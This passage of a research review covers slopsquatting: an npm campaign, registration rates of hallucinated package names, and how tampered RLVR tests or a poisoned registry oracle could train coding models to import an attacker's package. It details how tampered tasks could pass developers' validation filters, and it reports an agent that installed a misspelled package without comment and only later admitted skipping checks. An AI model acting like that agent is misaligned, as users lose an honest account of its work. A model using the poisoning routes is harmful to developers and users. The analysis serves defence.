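The slopsquatting label for these packages comes from the title of OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. In the text, OpenSourceMalware wrote more cautiously that the names appeared to be either slopsquats or randomly generated typosquats, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated this description. OpenSourceMalware gave no example of a model producing any of the names. Sonatype thought the attacker was automatically combining a few recurring words, and did not mention hallucination.

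CloudSEK found that the names are better explained as copies of the private package names of one company, the Russian financial group T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff). At least 850 of the 993 match T-Bank's naming patterns, and most of the rest are general banking terms that fit the same source. They include a family of 54 analytics packages, many of whose names contain internal service paths too specific for a model or a person to guess. The attacker must have had a real list of the company's systems, though CloudSEK couldn't establish how they got it.

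The malware's behavior suggests the same target. Before contacting the attacker's servers, the malware looked up T-Bank's internal package repository, apparently to check whether it was running inside the bank's network. OpenSourceMalware had noticed the same addresses but couldn't tell whether they were decoys. OSV's malware record for one of the packages, *MAL-2026-12276* (2026), also describes the package's name as consistent with dependency confusion.

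The campaign's likely predecessor fits this pattern too. OpenSourceMalware suspected that the same people had published more than 250 packages in April and May. SafeDep (2026) examined a batch from May that used the same infrastructure and found that every package had the version number 99.99.99. Such a high number helps in dependency confusion but would not help a slopsquatter, whose package does not compete with another of the same name.

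Only the plausible-looking names connect the August campaign to hallucination, and the evidence for dependency confusion is strong. The attacker might have used a model to extend the list of names, but nobody has shown this, and it still wouldn't make the victims' mistake a hallucination. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against anyone.

The campaign is still relevant to slopsquatting because it shows how easily an attacker can publish hundreds of packages. The operator used many disposable accounts, most of which published only one or a few packages. npm removed nine of the first ten packages on 1 August, but by 3 August three of those names carried live malware again.

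### How often someone registers an invented name

The best evidence on real registrations comes from an accidental disclosure. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, intending to keep it private. The next day, the list went by mistake into the study's public code repository and an open archive, where it stayed until 7 November. Most of the other invented names had never been public, so Churilov could use them to check whether publication had led people to register the listed names.

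Churilov preregistered the experiment, fixing the groups and the main test before looking up any name. The plan's timestamps come from a private repository, so outsiders cannot fully verify this order of events.

The published group was the 104 names that all five models invented. For the main comparison, Churilov used 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the models invented, since these are the most similar to the published names. After matching the two groups by name frequency and length, Churilov had 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

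| Group | Names | Registered by 7 November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, matched | 87 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Unpublished, matched | 101 | 2 | 2.0% |
| All published | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| All unpublished | 2,178 | 24 | 1.1% |
| All invented names | 2,282 | 25 | 1.1% |

In the matched groups, the registration rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for published names than for unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher, so publication had no detectable effect on registration.

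The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect. Churilov calculates that they could reliably detect only an increase in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 points, but it depends heavily on two registrations in the comparison group. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would have been about a 17% chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names. If it had tripled the rate, the chance would have been about 7%.

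It is also unclear how many people saw the list. The archive had 20 downloads, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository. The result of such an obscure leak is weak evidence of what would happen if someone advertised a similar list to criminals, so it is a poor argument for publishing one.

The overall rate, 25 names in about six months, is probably more useful than the comparison. Twenty-two were on PyPI and three were on npm. The median time before someone registered an unpublished name was 89 days.

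One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and its publisher said they were reserving the name. The one from the published list, which was also in the second version of the paper, was empty too. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so between one and 23 of the packages could be malicious, or 0.04% to 1.0% of all the invented names. The count leaves out names whose history was uncertain, including some removed malware with no creation date.

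The other registrations may have innocent explanations. PyPI gains well over 100,000 new projects in six months, and some of their creators will pick a plausible name that a model has also invented. Others may have asked a model to name their project. The experiment had no control group of equally plausible names that no model had invented, so it can't show whether hallucination made registration more likely.

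Churilov also found that at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had hosted malware before the study, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. npm has replaced the malware with its own placeholders, so an attacker can't simply take over those 13 names. The ten PyPI packages are gone, but it isn't known whether PyPI would let someone register their names again.

This overlap shows that attackers and models sometimes arrive at the same names, but not that the attackers got them from models, since many of the names could have been ordinary typosquats. It also means that removing a malicious package from a registry doesn't stop models from recommending it.

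### Coding agents

When an agent runs its own install commands, a person may not get the chance to notice a strange package name first. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) studied HalluSquatting, an attack similar to slopsquatting that uses GitHub repositories instead of registry packages. When a user asks for a repository by name alone, the model has to supply the owner's name in the address. Models invented the wrong owner for 92% of recent, fast-rising repositories, and outsiders could register some of the resulting addresses. Commercial coding assistants then downloaded material from the wrong addresses. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the researchers could run code remotely through popular assistants. The 92% rate probably doesn't apply to established packages, because models may have seen little or nothing about such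 new repositories in training.

Bagmar and Saraf gave agents ordinary requests to set up software projects whose instructions contained traps. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which the model runs commands. The agents almost always caught obvious misspellings of package names, but sometimes accepted subtler ones, such as a real name without its hyphen. They nearly always missed instructions to install from an untrusted server. The harness also affected the results. When the untrusted server was on the local machine, the same model caught the trap in all ten runs with one harness but in only nine of 30 with another. When the server was external, the second harness did better. The wrong names came from the instructions, not the model, so the results don't give a rate for slopsquatting. But they do suggest that agents often fail to use what they know.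 One agent installed a misspelled package without comment and, when asked later whether it had verified the package, listed the checks it had skipped.

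## How a tampered test could reward an attacker's package

Slopsquatters depend on mistakes that models already make. Someone who tampered with a coding model's training tests might be able to make one of those mistakes much more common, or teach the model a new one. This is an inference from how training uses test results to change the model, and measurements of some of the steps involved support it.

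### From a test result to a weight update

Many developers train coding models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) explains how GRPO turns test results into weight updates. In the simplest case, the verifier gives each attempt at a task a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for the group of attempts. It then makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

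The formula for the advantage is:

`A_i = (r_i - mean(r)) / std(r)`

Here `r_i` is the reward for attempt `i` in a group, and `r` stands for all the rewards in that group. `mean(r)` is their average, and `std(r)` is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. `A_i` is the advantage of attempt `i`.

Older methods trained a second neural network to predict how well the model would do, and compared each result with the prediction. GRPO compares each result with the group's average instead. This also accounts for the task's difficulty, since every attempt in the group is at the same task.

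In each batch of attempts, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, typically about 20%. It therefore takes many attempts rewarded for the same thing, rather than one lucky attempt, to create a lasting habit.

### One passing attempt in eight

In the date-reading example, the tampered test passes only solutions that import `PACKAGE-X`. The model makes eight attempts. All eight read the dates correctly, but only one imports the package, so that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0.

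The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The population standard deviation, which divides by eight rather than seven, is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.331. The passing attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65. Each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with this formula and the same group size in *Backdoors in RLVR*.

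The update makes everything in the passing attempt more likely, including the import, and makes seven correct solutions less likely. The import is the only part that all passing attempts share, so the increases in its likelihood add up over many groups.

The size of the push depends on how many attempts pass:

| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
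|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

If all eight attempts pass, or none does, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A tampered test that no attempt passes therefore has no effect on the model. When Verma trained a model on a task it could not do, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

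Once the model imports `PACKAGE-X` every time, all eight attempts pass and the task stops changing the weights. From then on, the task would appear in the training records only as an easy one that the model had mastered.

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) left it out in *CodeMidas*, where they trained a Xiaomi model with 32 attempts per task. If one of the 32 attempts passed, it would get about +0.97 and each of the others about −0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of these values but not their signs.

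### Why an invented name is easier to reinforce

This kind of training can reward an import only if the model writes it. If the model imports `PACKAGE-X` with probability p in each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts imports it is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is about 28% for p = 0.04 and about 0.08% for p = 0.0001. With 32 attempts, the chances rise to about 73% and 0.32%.

These chances matter because an attacker can probably add only a limited number of tasks. In a different attack on RLVR, Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks and went through the training data five times. At that scale, an attacker would get 1,000 groups of eight attempts. With p = 0.04, about 280 of the groups would contain the import even if p stayed constant, and each success would make the next more likely. With p = 0.0001, the model would write the import less than once on average in all 8,000 attempts,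 and there is a 45% chance it would never write it.

A name the model already tends to invent is therefore much easier to reinforce than an arbitrary one. If the attacker has registered the name or put a package with that name in the sandbox, the model's guess, which would normally crash the program, works and earns a reward.

The value of 0.04 is similar to the hallucination rates in Churilov's study, but those rates cover all invented names together. Each of the 104 shared names appeared, on average, in about one of every 7,700 answers, which gives a p of only about 0.00013. An attacker could get a much higher p by choosing a task close to the questions that trigger the name. But in Spracklen and colleagues' repetition test, some invented names came back in all ten runs. A tampered test would add little for names like those, because all eight attempts would import the package and pass.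 It would add the most for names that a model writes only some of the time.

An attempt that imports the package can also fail because the rest of its solution is wrong. If only half of the importing attempts read the dates correctly, a p of 0.04 is effectively 0.02, and the chance of at least one pass in a group of eight falls from 28% to 15%. Models that invent a package usually invent its functions too. If the attacker's package lacks the functions the model calls, the program crashes, and training discourages the import. The attacker would have to predict those functions as well as the name, unless the test only checked for the import.

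### When the task names the package

The attack can work without hallucination, because the model may import `PACKAGE-X` if the task description specifies it or the project's files already use it.

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works outside training. They added a recommendation for a made-up package to the standing instructions that a coding model reads before each task, then gave five open models ordinary Python requests. On prompts written around popular packages, the share of answers that used the made-up package ranged from 7.14% for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On some other prompts, the share was as low as 1.52%.

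Even the smaller of these rates would be enough for training to reinforce the import. At 7.14%, about 45% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one with the import. At 87.5%, nearly all groups would, but in about a third of groups all eight attempts would contain it, leaving no difference between them to reinforce.

Text that a model looks up can also lead it to recommend an attacker's package. In *ImportSnare* (2025), planted documentation did this in 67% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51% with DeepSeek-R1.

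However, models don't follow every suggestion. Bagmar and Saraf put an error message in a project's code telling the reader to install a real but unrelated package. Every combination of model and harness refused in every run. The agents noticed that the project's dependency list didn't include the package and that the project already contained a module of the same name. The package's name also mattered when Liu and colleagues recommended a slight misspelling of a popular package. Two of the five models never used it, apparently because they corrected the spelling.

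Naming the package in the task also has drawbacks for the attacker. A model that imports `PACKAGE-X` because the task mentions it may learn only to follow the task's instructions, which it mostly did already. It might not import the package for users, whose tasks won't mention it. If the model invents the name unprompted, training reinforces importing the package unprompted, which is what the attacker wants. A reviewer can also more easily notice a package name in the task text.

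### Four conditions for the attack

The attack seems to need all of the following:

1. The model sometimes writes the import when it attempts the task.
2. The sandbox can load the package, both while the model works and when the tests run.
3. The tests pass attempts that import the package more often than attempts that don't.
4. The habit carries over to users' tasks, and the attacker controls the package's name when it does.

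This list comes from analysing the training method, not from an experiment. Nobody appears to have measured how often the conditions all hold at once, so any probability given for the whole attack would be a guess.

### Getting the package into the sandbox

A sandbox can load `PACKAGE-X` if the model can download it during the attempt, or if the package is already in the container image, the stored copy of files and software from which each sandbox starts.

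Some training systems do allow downloads. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Developers set network permissions for each task, and the paper's sample configuration allows access to PyPI but blocks npm. Some agents have used network access to install newer releases of packages and look for a ready-made version of the function they were supposed to write.

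Downloading `PACKAGE-X` during the attempt may not be enough, because some developers run the tests in a separate environment. *One to More, More to One* (2026) copies the model's source code changes into a fresh sandbox and tests them there, without the packages the model installed during the attempt. *LEGO-RL* (2026) treats a test run that needs the network as a fault and packages everything the tests require in advance. In systems like these, the attacker would have to get `PACKAGE-X` into the image used for scoring. Cutting off the network would block downloads but wouldn't remove a package already in that image.

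Scanning the training images for malware might find nothing. Training rewards the import regardless of what the package does, so the attacker can put a harmless version in the images and add malware only to the public version.

### Separating importing attempts from the rest

A test that checks only the dates would pass solutions with and without `PACKAGE-X`, so the model would have no consistent reason to prefer either. The tampered test has to treat the two kinds of solution differently. It could look for the import directly, which would be conspicuous, or depend on a quirk of the package's output.

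A tampered test can reward importing the attacker's package even if some attempts pass without it. Suppose four of eight attempts import the package and all four pass, while only two of the other four pass. Each pass gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The importing attempts average +0.58 and the others −0.58, so training still favours the import. A reviewer might mistake such a test for a strict one.

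Tests that have not been tampered with can favour a particular package too. If a project stores its data in objects from one library, its tests will probably require those objects, and a solution that uses something else will fail. A test that works only with one package is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Random mistakes in the rewards would partly cancel out over many attempts, but mistakes in a test suite generally don't. As *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. A tampered test is just as consistent, but its error is to reject correct programs. Flawed suites are also common enough to make a tampered one somewhat harder to notice. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 19.4% of 873 attempts from one published training set had passed with code that behaved differently from the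 correct fix.

### From training to users' programs

A model can carry what it learns in training environments over to other work. After training on the CodeMidas tasks, Xiaomi's model solved 21.7% of the problems in an outside benchmark called DeepSWE, up from 10.0%. Its working habits also carried over to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it read or searched the project's files about 35 times before its first edit, up from 23 early in training.

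Those habits help with almost any programming task, so the comparison is generous to the attacker. A preference for `PACKAGE-X` helps only where a tampered test rewards it. Most of the training set would discourage it, because the package would normally be missing from an untampered environment, and an attempt that imported it would crash and get a negative advantage. The model might then learn to use the package only for reading dates, or only after checking that it is installed.

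A habit of importing the package only to read dates could still be useful to an attacker, since many people need to read dates. A habit of first checking whether the package is installed would be much less useful, because most users' machines wouldn't have it. A model can also limit the import to tasks with cues that distinguish the tampered ones, such as an unusual folder layout.

If the package is already in the training image, training rewards the line `import PACKAGE-X` but never an install command. On a user's machine, the import would fail until the user or an agent installed the package. The attacker would want the install name to match the import name, so that anyone who guessed the install name from the import line would get the attacker's package.

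The attacker also has to control the public name by the time users get the model, which may be months after training. If a registry removed the package before then, the model might still recommend it, but installing it would fail unless someone else had registered the name.

### Who could alter a training task

A training task usually combines project code, a container image, tests and a reference solution (a known correct answer) from different sources. An attacker who controls only one of these parts can rarely get their package rewarded.

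| Part the attacker controls | What it provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | A copy of the package that programs can load | A test that rewards the import |
| Tests | A reward for the import | A loadable copy of the package and a reference solution that passes |
| Reference solution | A solution that passes the tampered test | The test itself and a loadable copy of the package |
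| Original software project | Possibly all of these, if the developers reuse them | Control over any tests the developers rewrite |

Owners of open-source projects, and contributors whose changes they accept, are best placed to make a test reward an attacker's package. CodeMidas contains 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases. To create a task, an AI agent removes a function from a project, keeps the original as the reference solution and installs the project's declared dependencies. A project that already used `PACKAGE-X` would therefore supply both the installed package and a reference solution that imports it, so an attacker would not need to break into the developers' systems.

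The tests would be harder for an attacker to control. In CodeMidas, an agent writes new tests by running the original code, then reviews each check and removes any that depend on internal details missing from the task description. That review should catch a check that explicitly requires a particular import. Developers who reuse a project's own tests don't have this protection.

Other people could interfere later. Someone who publishes a ready-made set of tasks controls every part of them, and many developers use public training data. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists one public collection of worked reasoning with 76,000 downloads a month. A contractor who builds environments, an employee, or an intruder with access to stored images could also make changes.

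Two papers on similar risks treat the supplier of an environment as a possible attacker, though neither involved coding tests. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) covers attacks on AI agents through their training data, the underlying model and the environments in which developers collect examples. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that the supplier of a robot simulator, without seeing or changing the rewards, could plant hidden behaviour in a system trained in it.

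The number of environments makes checking by hand difficult. In one week of 2026, DeepSeek's container system used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, each holding the code and dependencies for a task. AI agents build many of these environments, and a separate internal platform checks their quality. An agent could hallucinate a package name while building an environment and install a package that an attacker had registered under that name. That would put the package in the image, but a test would still have to reward its use.

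### Why the usual check would accept the task

Developers commonly check a new task by running its tests on the unfinished starting code, which should fail, and on the reference solution, which should pass. Ye and colleagues run the tests in six fresh containers and require both runs of the starting code to fail and all four runs of the reference solution to pass.

Suppose the tampered date-reading task comes with a reference solution that imports `PACKAGE-X`. The starting code can't read dates, so it fails both times. The reference solution reads dates and imports the package, so it passes all four times and the task is accepted.

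The check runs only those two programs, so it would miss the tampering unless someone also ran a correct solution that didn't import the package. Repeating the runs helps find tests whose results vary, but this test gives the same wrong result every time. The check does stop an attacker who controls only the tests, because an untampered reference solution would fail them.

CodeMidas has two later filters that could catch the task. In one, a coding agent attempts each task four times and a second agent reviews the results. The reviewer looks for correct solutions that fail, among other problems, and one confirmed case is enough to reject the task. Most attempts at the date-reading task would be correct solutions that fail. The attacker could try to avoid rejection by requiring `PACKAGE-X` in the task description, so that solutions without it no longer counted as correct. But then the description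 would name the package, and the model might learn only to follow the description.

The other filter has a frontier model, one of the most capable available, attempt each task several times. The developers keep the task only if some attempts pass and some fail. This would remove most tampered tasks with an arbitrary package name, because no attempt would pass. With eight attempts, a task would survive about 28% of the time if each attempt had a 4% chance of passing, but only 0.08% of the time if that chance were 0.01%. The surviving tampered tasks would therefore tend to be those with package names the model was already likely to write.

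That helps the attacker only if the model being trained also tends to hallucinate the same name, so the best choice would be a name that several models hallucinate.

Developers have reasons to use such filters even if they aren't worried about attackers. Ye and colleagues got better results from 3,000 filtered tasks than from about 8,000 that had not been cleaned, checked or filtered. But their filters screen for faulty tasks in general, and nobody appears to have tried them on tasks designed to get past them.

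### The nearest published experiment

The closest published work to a direct demonstration is an experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, who trained a model on 20,000 programming examples with written-out reasoning. In 200 of them (1%), they altered the reasoning but left the questions and final answers unchanged. None of the 200 questions was about web scraping (extracting data from websites), but the altered reasoning included passages about it that used an unverified package instead of the usual one. When the researchers later asked the model for web-scraping programs, it imported the unverified package in 98% of cases.

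This is good evidence that a small amount of poisoned training data can create a preference for a particular package, even in tasks unlike those in the poisoned data. This preference may also be hard to remove. In another test of the same method, further training on clean examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%.

But the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate text that someone else has written, so the attacker could put the package's name in that text. In RLVR, the model has to write the name itself before a test can reward it, the package has to load, and the tampered task has to pass the developers' checks. The experiment involved none of those steps, so it is evidence that a habit of importing a package can carry over to users' tasks, but not that a tampered test could create the habit.

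## When the package registry supplies the training signal

An attacker might not need to tamper with a test. Developers who want to train a model not to invent packages have to separate real names from invented ones, and the easiest way is to look each name up on the registry. A registry oracle does this lookup during training and labels each name as valid or hallucinated. Anyone can change a missing name's label to valid by registering it.

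In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) built a training method, Adaptive Unlearning, on such a lookup and pointed out this weakness themselves. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2024 study of 16 models. The method changes the weights of models already in use to stop them from inventing packages, without retraining them from scratch.

### How Adaptive Unlearning works

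The method repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. The current model writes code for a set of prompts, then lists the packages that the code requires and others that would help with the task.
2. A program looks up each package name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list.
3. The program labels every token as part of a valid name, part of a hallucinated name, or neither.
4. The model trains on the labelled answers, going over the same ones many times before the program collects new ones.
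5. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of sampling, the model rewords it. The new version should call for different code that needs the same packages.

The model writes all the text it trains on, and nobody has to label anything by hand. With a single pass over each set of answers in step 4, 13.8% of the package names were still hallucinated after training, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes. The rate stayed above 10% without rewording the prompts and fell to 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt, although ten were worse than six.

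### The three-part loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the developers want. In Adaptive Unlearning the loss has a separate part for each kind of token:

`L = 1.00 × CE(valid names) + 1.25 × NPO(hallucinated names) + 1.00 × CE(other tokens)`

CE is cross-entropy, which for one token is `−log p`, where `p` is the probability the model gives that token. It shrinks towards zero as `p` approaches 1, so minimizing this part makes the valid names in the model's answers more likely.

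NPO, or negative preference optimization, has the opposite effect on hallucinated names:

`NPO = −log σ(−β × log(p / p_ref))`

Here `p_ref` is the probability that the original model gave the name, `β` sets the strength of the suppression, and `σ` is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the name becomes less likely than it was in the original model. Training also suppresses the name less strongly as it becomes rarer, which makes training more stable. Gradient ascent, an older method that maximises the model's error on unwanted text, can continue until the model writes gibberish.

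The third part covers prompt, code and punctuation tokens, and keeps the rest of the model's behaviour steady. When an early version of the method ignored these tokens, the model got much worse at coding and sometimes didn't stop writing.

For a prompt about a web framework, training lowered the probabilities of two invented names from high values towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from near zero to near certainty. The lookup counted the latter two as valid packages, but `wsgiref` comes with Python, so a valid label doesn't mean the user should install the package.

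### Results on two models

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two open coding models from DeepSeek, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions with stricter tests.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 16B before | 16B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated share of package names | 21.23% | 2.56% | 27.75% | 6.13% |
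| HumanEval | 66.5% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 62.2% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| MBPP | 74.1% | 74.3% | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| MBPP+ | 65.1% | 62.2% | 70.4% | 68.8% |
| Average of the four benchmarks | 67.0% | 68.6% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

Adaptive Unlearning reduced hallucinations by 88% on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. The smaller model's coding scores rose slightly on average, but the larger model got worse on all four benchmarks. Gradient ascent barely changed the larger model's average coding score and halved its hallucination rate, to 13.75%, so a developer who cared most about coding ability might prefer it. The comparison is slightly uneven because Adaptive Unlearning ran at a higher learning rate and its results come from the best saved version of each model.

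The prompts are a bigger limitation. Training used only 20, all chosen because the original model answered them with at least one real package and at least one invented one, which explains the high starting rates. ChatGPT wrote the 40 held-out test prompts by rewording each training prompt twice, so the results show that the fix still works when the wording changes, but not that it works on new tasks.

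Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. They also reinforced valid names and suppressed hallucinated ones, but changed only a few small parts of each model. They trained on 50 prompts at a time and tested on hundreds of others. The hallucinated share of names fell by 65.4% on the unseen prompts when they asked for package recommendations, but by only 12.8% when they asked for code. Adaptive Unlearning's test also asked the model to list packages, so the method's effect on imports in ordinary code could be smaller than the table suggests.

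According to *PackMonitor* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the package hallucination rate as low as 2.66% in the 2024 study, although such training tends to make models worse at other things.

### One name before and after registration

Suppose a model often answers a certain question with `PACKAGE-Y`, a name it made up. If we treat the name as one token with an initial probability of 0.20 and set `β` to 1, the NPO formula reduces to `log(1 + p / 0.20)`. The table gives the name's contribution to the loss, including the weights of 1.25 and 1.00.

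| Probability of `PACKAGE-Y` | Loss if nobody has registered it | Loss if someone has |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 3.91 |
| 0.20 (at the start) | 0.87 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.13 | 0.11 |

While a hallucinated package name is missing from PyPI, the loss is lowest when the model almost never writes it. If an attacker registers the name before the developers save their copy of the package list, training reinforces the name instead of suppressing it, and the loss is lowest when the model writes it nearly every time. The attacker can do this just by uploading a package, without access to the prompts, the model or the training code.

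Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and list it as a limitation of their method. They did not test it as an attack. The direction of the effect follows from the loss, but its size is unknown. (*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) uses the same name for a different attack, in which someone corrupts a database that AI agents consult while they work.)

As in GRPO, training can reinforce only what the model writes. Adaptive Unlearning keeps five samples per prompt in each round, so a name with a probability of 0.20 per sample has about a 67% chance of appearing at least once. Once the name appears, the rewording step would help the attacker by teaching the model to recommend `PACKAGE-Y` across many phrasings of the question.

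Poisoning might also work better on some models than others. When the researchers reinforced valid names without suppressing hallucinated ones, the 7B model's hallucination rate still fell to 12.06%, but the 16B model's fell only to 24.08%. The same reinforcement would favor an attacker's package name, so the smaller model may be easier to poison. However, the training settings differed between those runs, so this is only weak evidence.

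Developers would probably not notice the poisoning from their test results. The researchers used one saved package list for both training and testing, so a model that had learned to recommend `PACKAGE-Y` every time would get a better hallucination score. Coding benchmarks wouldn't help much, since their short Python problems seldom need outside packages. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes a tool that checks finished code and calls the tool's lookup "structurally blind" to names an attacker has already registered.

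The labels can be wrong even without an attacker. If a model recommends a wrong package name that is registered, such as `tabula`, the lookup accepts it and training reinforces the mistake. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a shift from invented names to wrong but registered ones, and it's impossible to tell from the published rates.

### How likely poisoned labels are

Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of invented package names within six months, and concluded that the conditions for oracle poisoning occur, but rarely. At that rate, if a training run produced 500 different invented names, about five would be registered and change label within six months. Even if the new owners were harmless, training would teach the model to recommend their packages for the wrong task.

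The 1% figure is weak evidence about a deliberate attack, in which someone would pick names the model often produces and register them all. It also covers only names that were still unregistered in April 2026, so it leaves out any registered earlier. Registrations also accumulate, so if the rate held steady, about 4% of the names would have an owner after two years.

The attacker would gain more than from ordinary slopsquatting, which reaches only the share of users to whom the model already suggests the hallucinated package name. Training that successfully suppressed the name would cut that share to almost nothing, but poisoned training could raise it well above where it started.

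All this depends on developers training their models this way. Spracklen and colleagues propose that companies use the method to fix hallucinations that users report between releases. None of the large AI companies appears to have said that it uses a registry oracle. If a company did use one, attackers could see invented names in public reports and register them before the company saved its next package list.

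### Auditing the package list

Spracklen and colleagues recommend an audited registry snapshot as the remedy. This is a saved copy of the package list that someone has checked for attackers' registrations. Saving a copy already protects against names that attackers register afterward. The audit has to find the names they registered earlier, and the researchers did not specify how to do it.

Checking release dates can partly protect the training signal from attackers. Liu and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues counted a package as valid only if it was older than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Under that rule, if an attacker sees a new model invent `PACKAGE-Y` and then registers the name, the package still counts as invalid and training continues to suppress the name. Registries publish release dates, so developers can apply such a rule with any cutoff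 date.

The date check wrongly penalises good packages that are newer than the cutoff. More seriously, it does not stop an attacker who saw an older model invent a name and registered it before the cutoff. Different models invent some of the same names, so a name that an attacker registered one year could pass the check for a model trained the next.

An older list would also label as valid any malware that was live at the time, even if the registry has since removed it. Churilov found that models still suggest some of those names. A current npm list can have a similar problem, because a plain lookup accepts the placeholder packages that have replaced malware. Training would then teach the model to recommend an empty package. An audit should therefore check names against malware records as well as dates.

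The audit might not take much work. Auditors need to check only the package names that the model produces, and could start with those missing from an older list but present in a newer one. In Churilov's data, that would have meant checking 25 packages.

If auditors were unsure about a name, it would be safer to leave it out of the loss. Moving `PACKAGE-Y` to the group for ordinary tokens could still make the model more likely to generate it, because that group has the same formula and default weight as the group for valid names.

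### Existence as a reward in reinforcement learning

Adaptive Unlearning is fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The model learns from its own samples, as in RLVR, but the loss acts directly on the tokens in each package name, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score.

A reward for naming packages that exist would have the same flaw. Suppose the reward is 1 if the package in an answer exists and 0 if it doesn't. In eight attempts, the model names `PACKAGE-Y` three times, other invented packages three times and the right package twice. If nobody has registered `PACKAGE-Y`, only the two correct answers pass, and the GRPO formula gives each attempt that names `PACKAGE-Y` an advantage of −0.58. If an attacker has registered it, five attempts pass, and the answers naming the attacker's package get the same advantage as the correct ones, +0.77.

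The attacker gains less if the other attempts all name real packages. Once `PACKAGE-Y` exists, all eight attempts pass, so every advantage is zero. Registering the package then removes the penalty for the name without reinforcing it, whereas Adaptive Unlearning would reinforce the name in both cases.

No published work appears to have used package existence as a reward in reinforcement learning. The closest example is a Stanford student project on academic citations, Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Goyal trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, looking up each reference in two databases of academic publications. The penalty for an invented reference was twice the reward for a real one. On 40 medical questions, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, then rose slightly with further training.

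On one niche question, the model also drifted towards famous papers on other topics, the citation equivalent of a misnamed package, because the reward measured whether papers existed and not whether they were relevant. Goyal calls the lookup an "unspoofable" signal, and it accepted no false references in a small test. That result is only evidence that the model can't fool the lookup. An outsider who got a matching record into one of the databases could still make an invented reference count as real, though this is probably harder than uploading a package to PyPI.

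Checking names against a closed list avoids the problem. *DR Tulu* (2025) rewards a research model partly for the share of its citation labels that match entries in a store of text snippets. The labels have no meaning outside that store, so an outsider can't register one.

*PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write scripts that install everything a software project needs. An empty answer earned −1, and a script that failed earned 0. A script that ran earned up to 1, losing 0.01 for each remaining problem with the project's imports. To save computing power, the researchers had another language model predict these outcomes instead of running the scripts, so no registry influenced the reward directly. If they had run every script, someone who registered a package name the model had invented could have turned a failed installation into a successful one.

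Real installations did matter earlier in the same project. Before the reinforcement learning, Kovrigin and colleagues trained the small model to imitate 2,500 scripts from a larger one, having discarded any script that ended with an error. A script that installed an attacker's package could have passed that filter if everything else in it worked, though there is no sign that this happened.

Developers could also accidentally build an existence check into a training environment. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a code-generation system that finds each missing import, checks that PyPI lists a package of that name and installs it. The system isn't meant for training models, but if a training sandbox did the same, even a sound test could reward an invented import once someone had registered the name.

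## What experiments show about poisoned and faulty rewards

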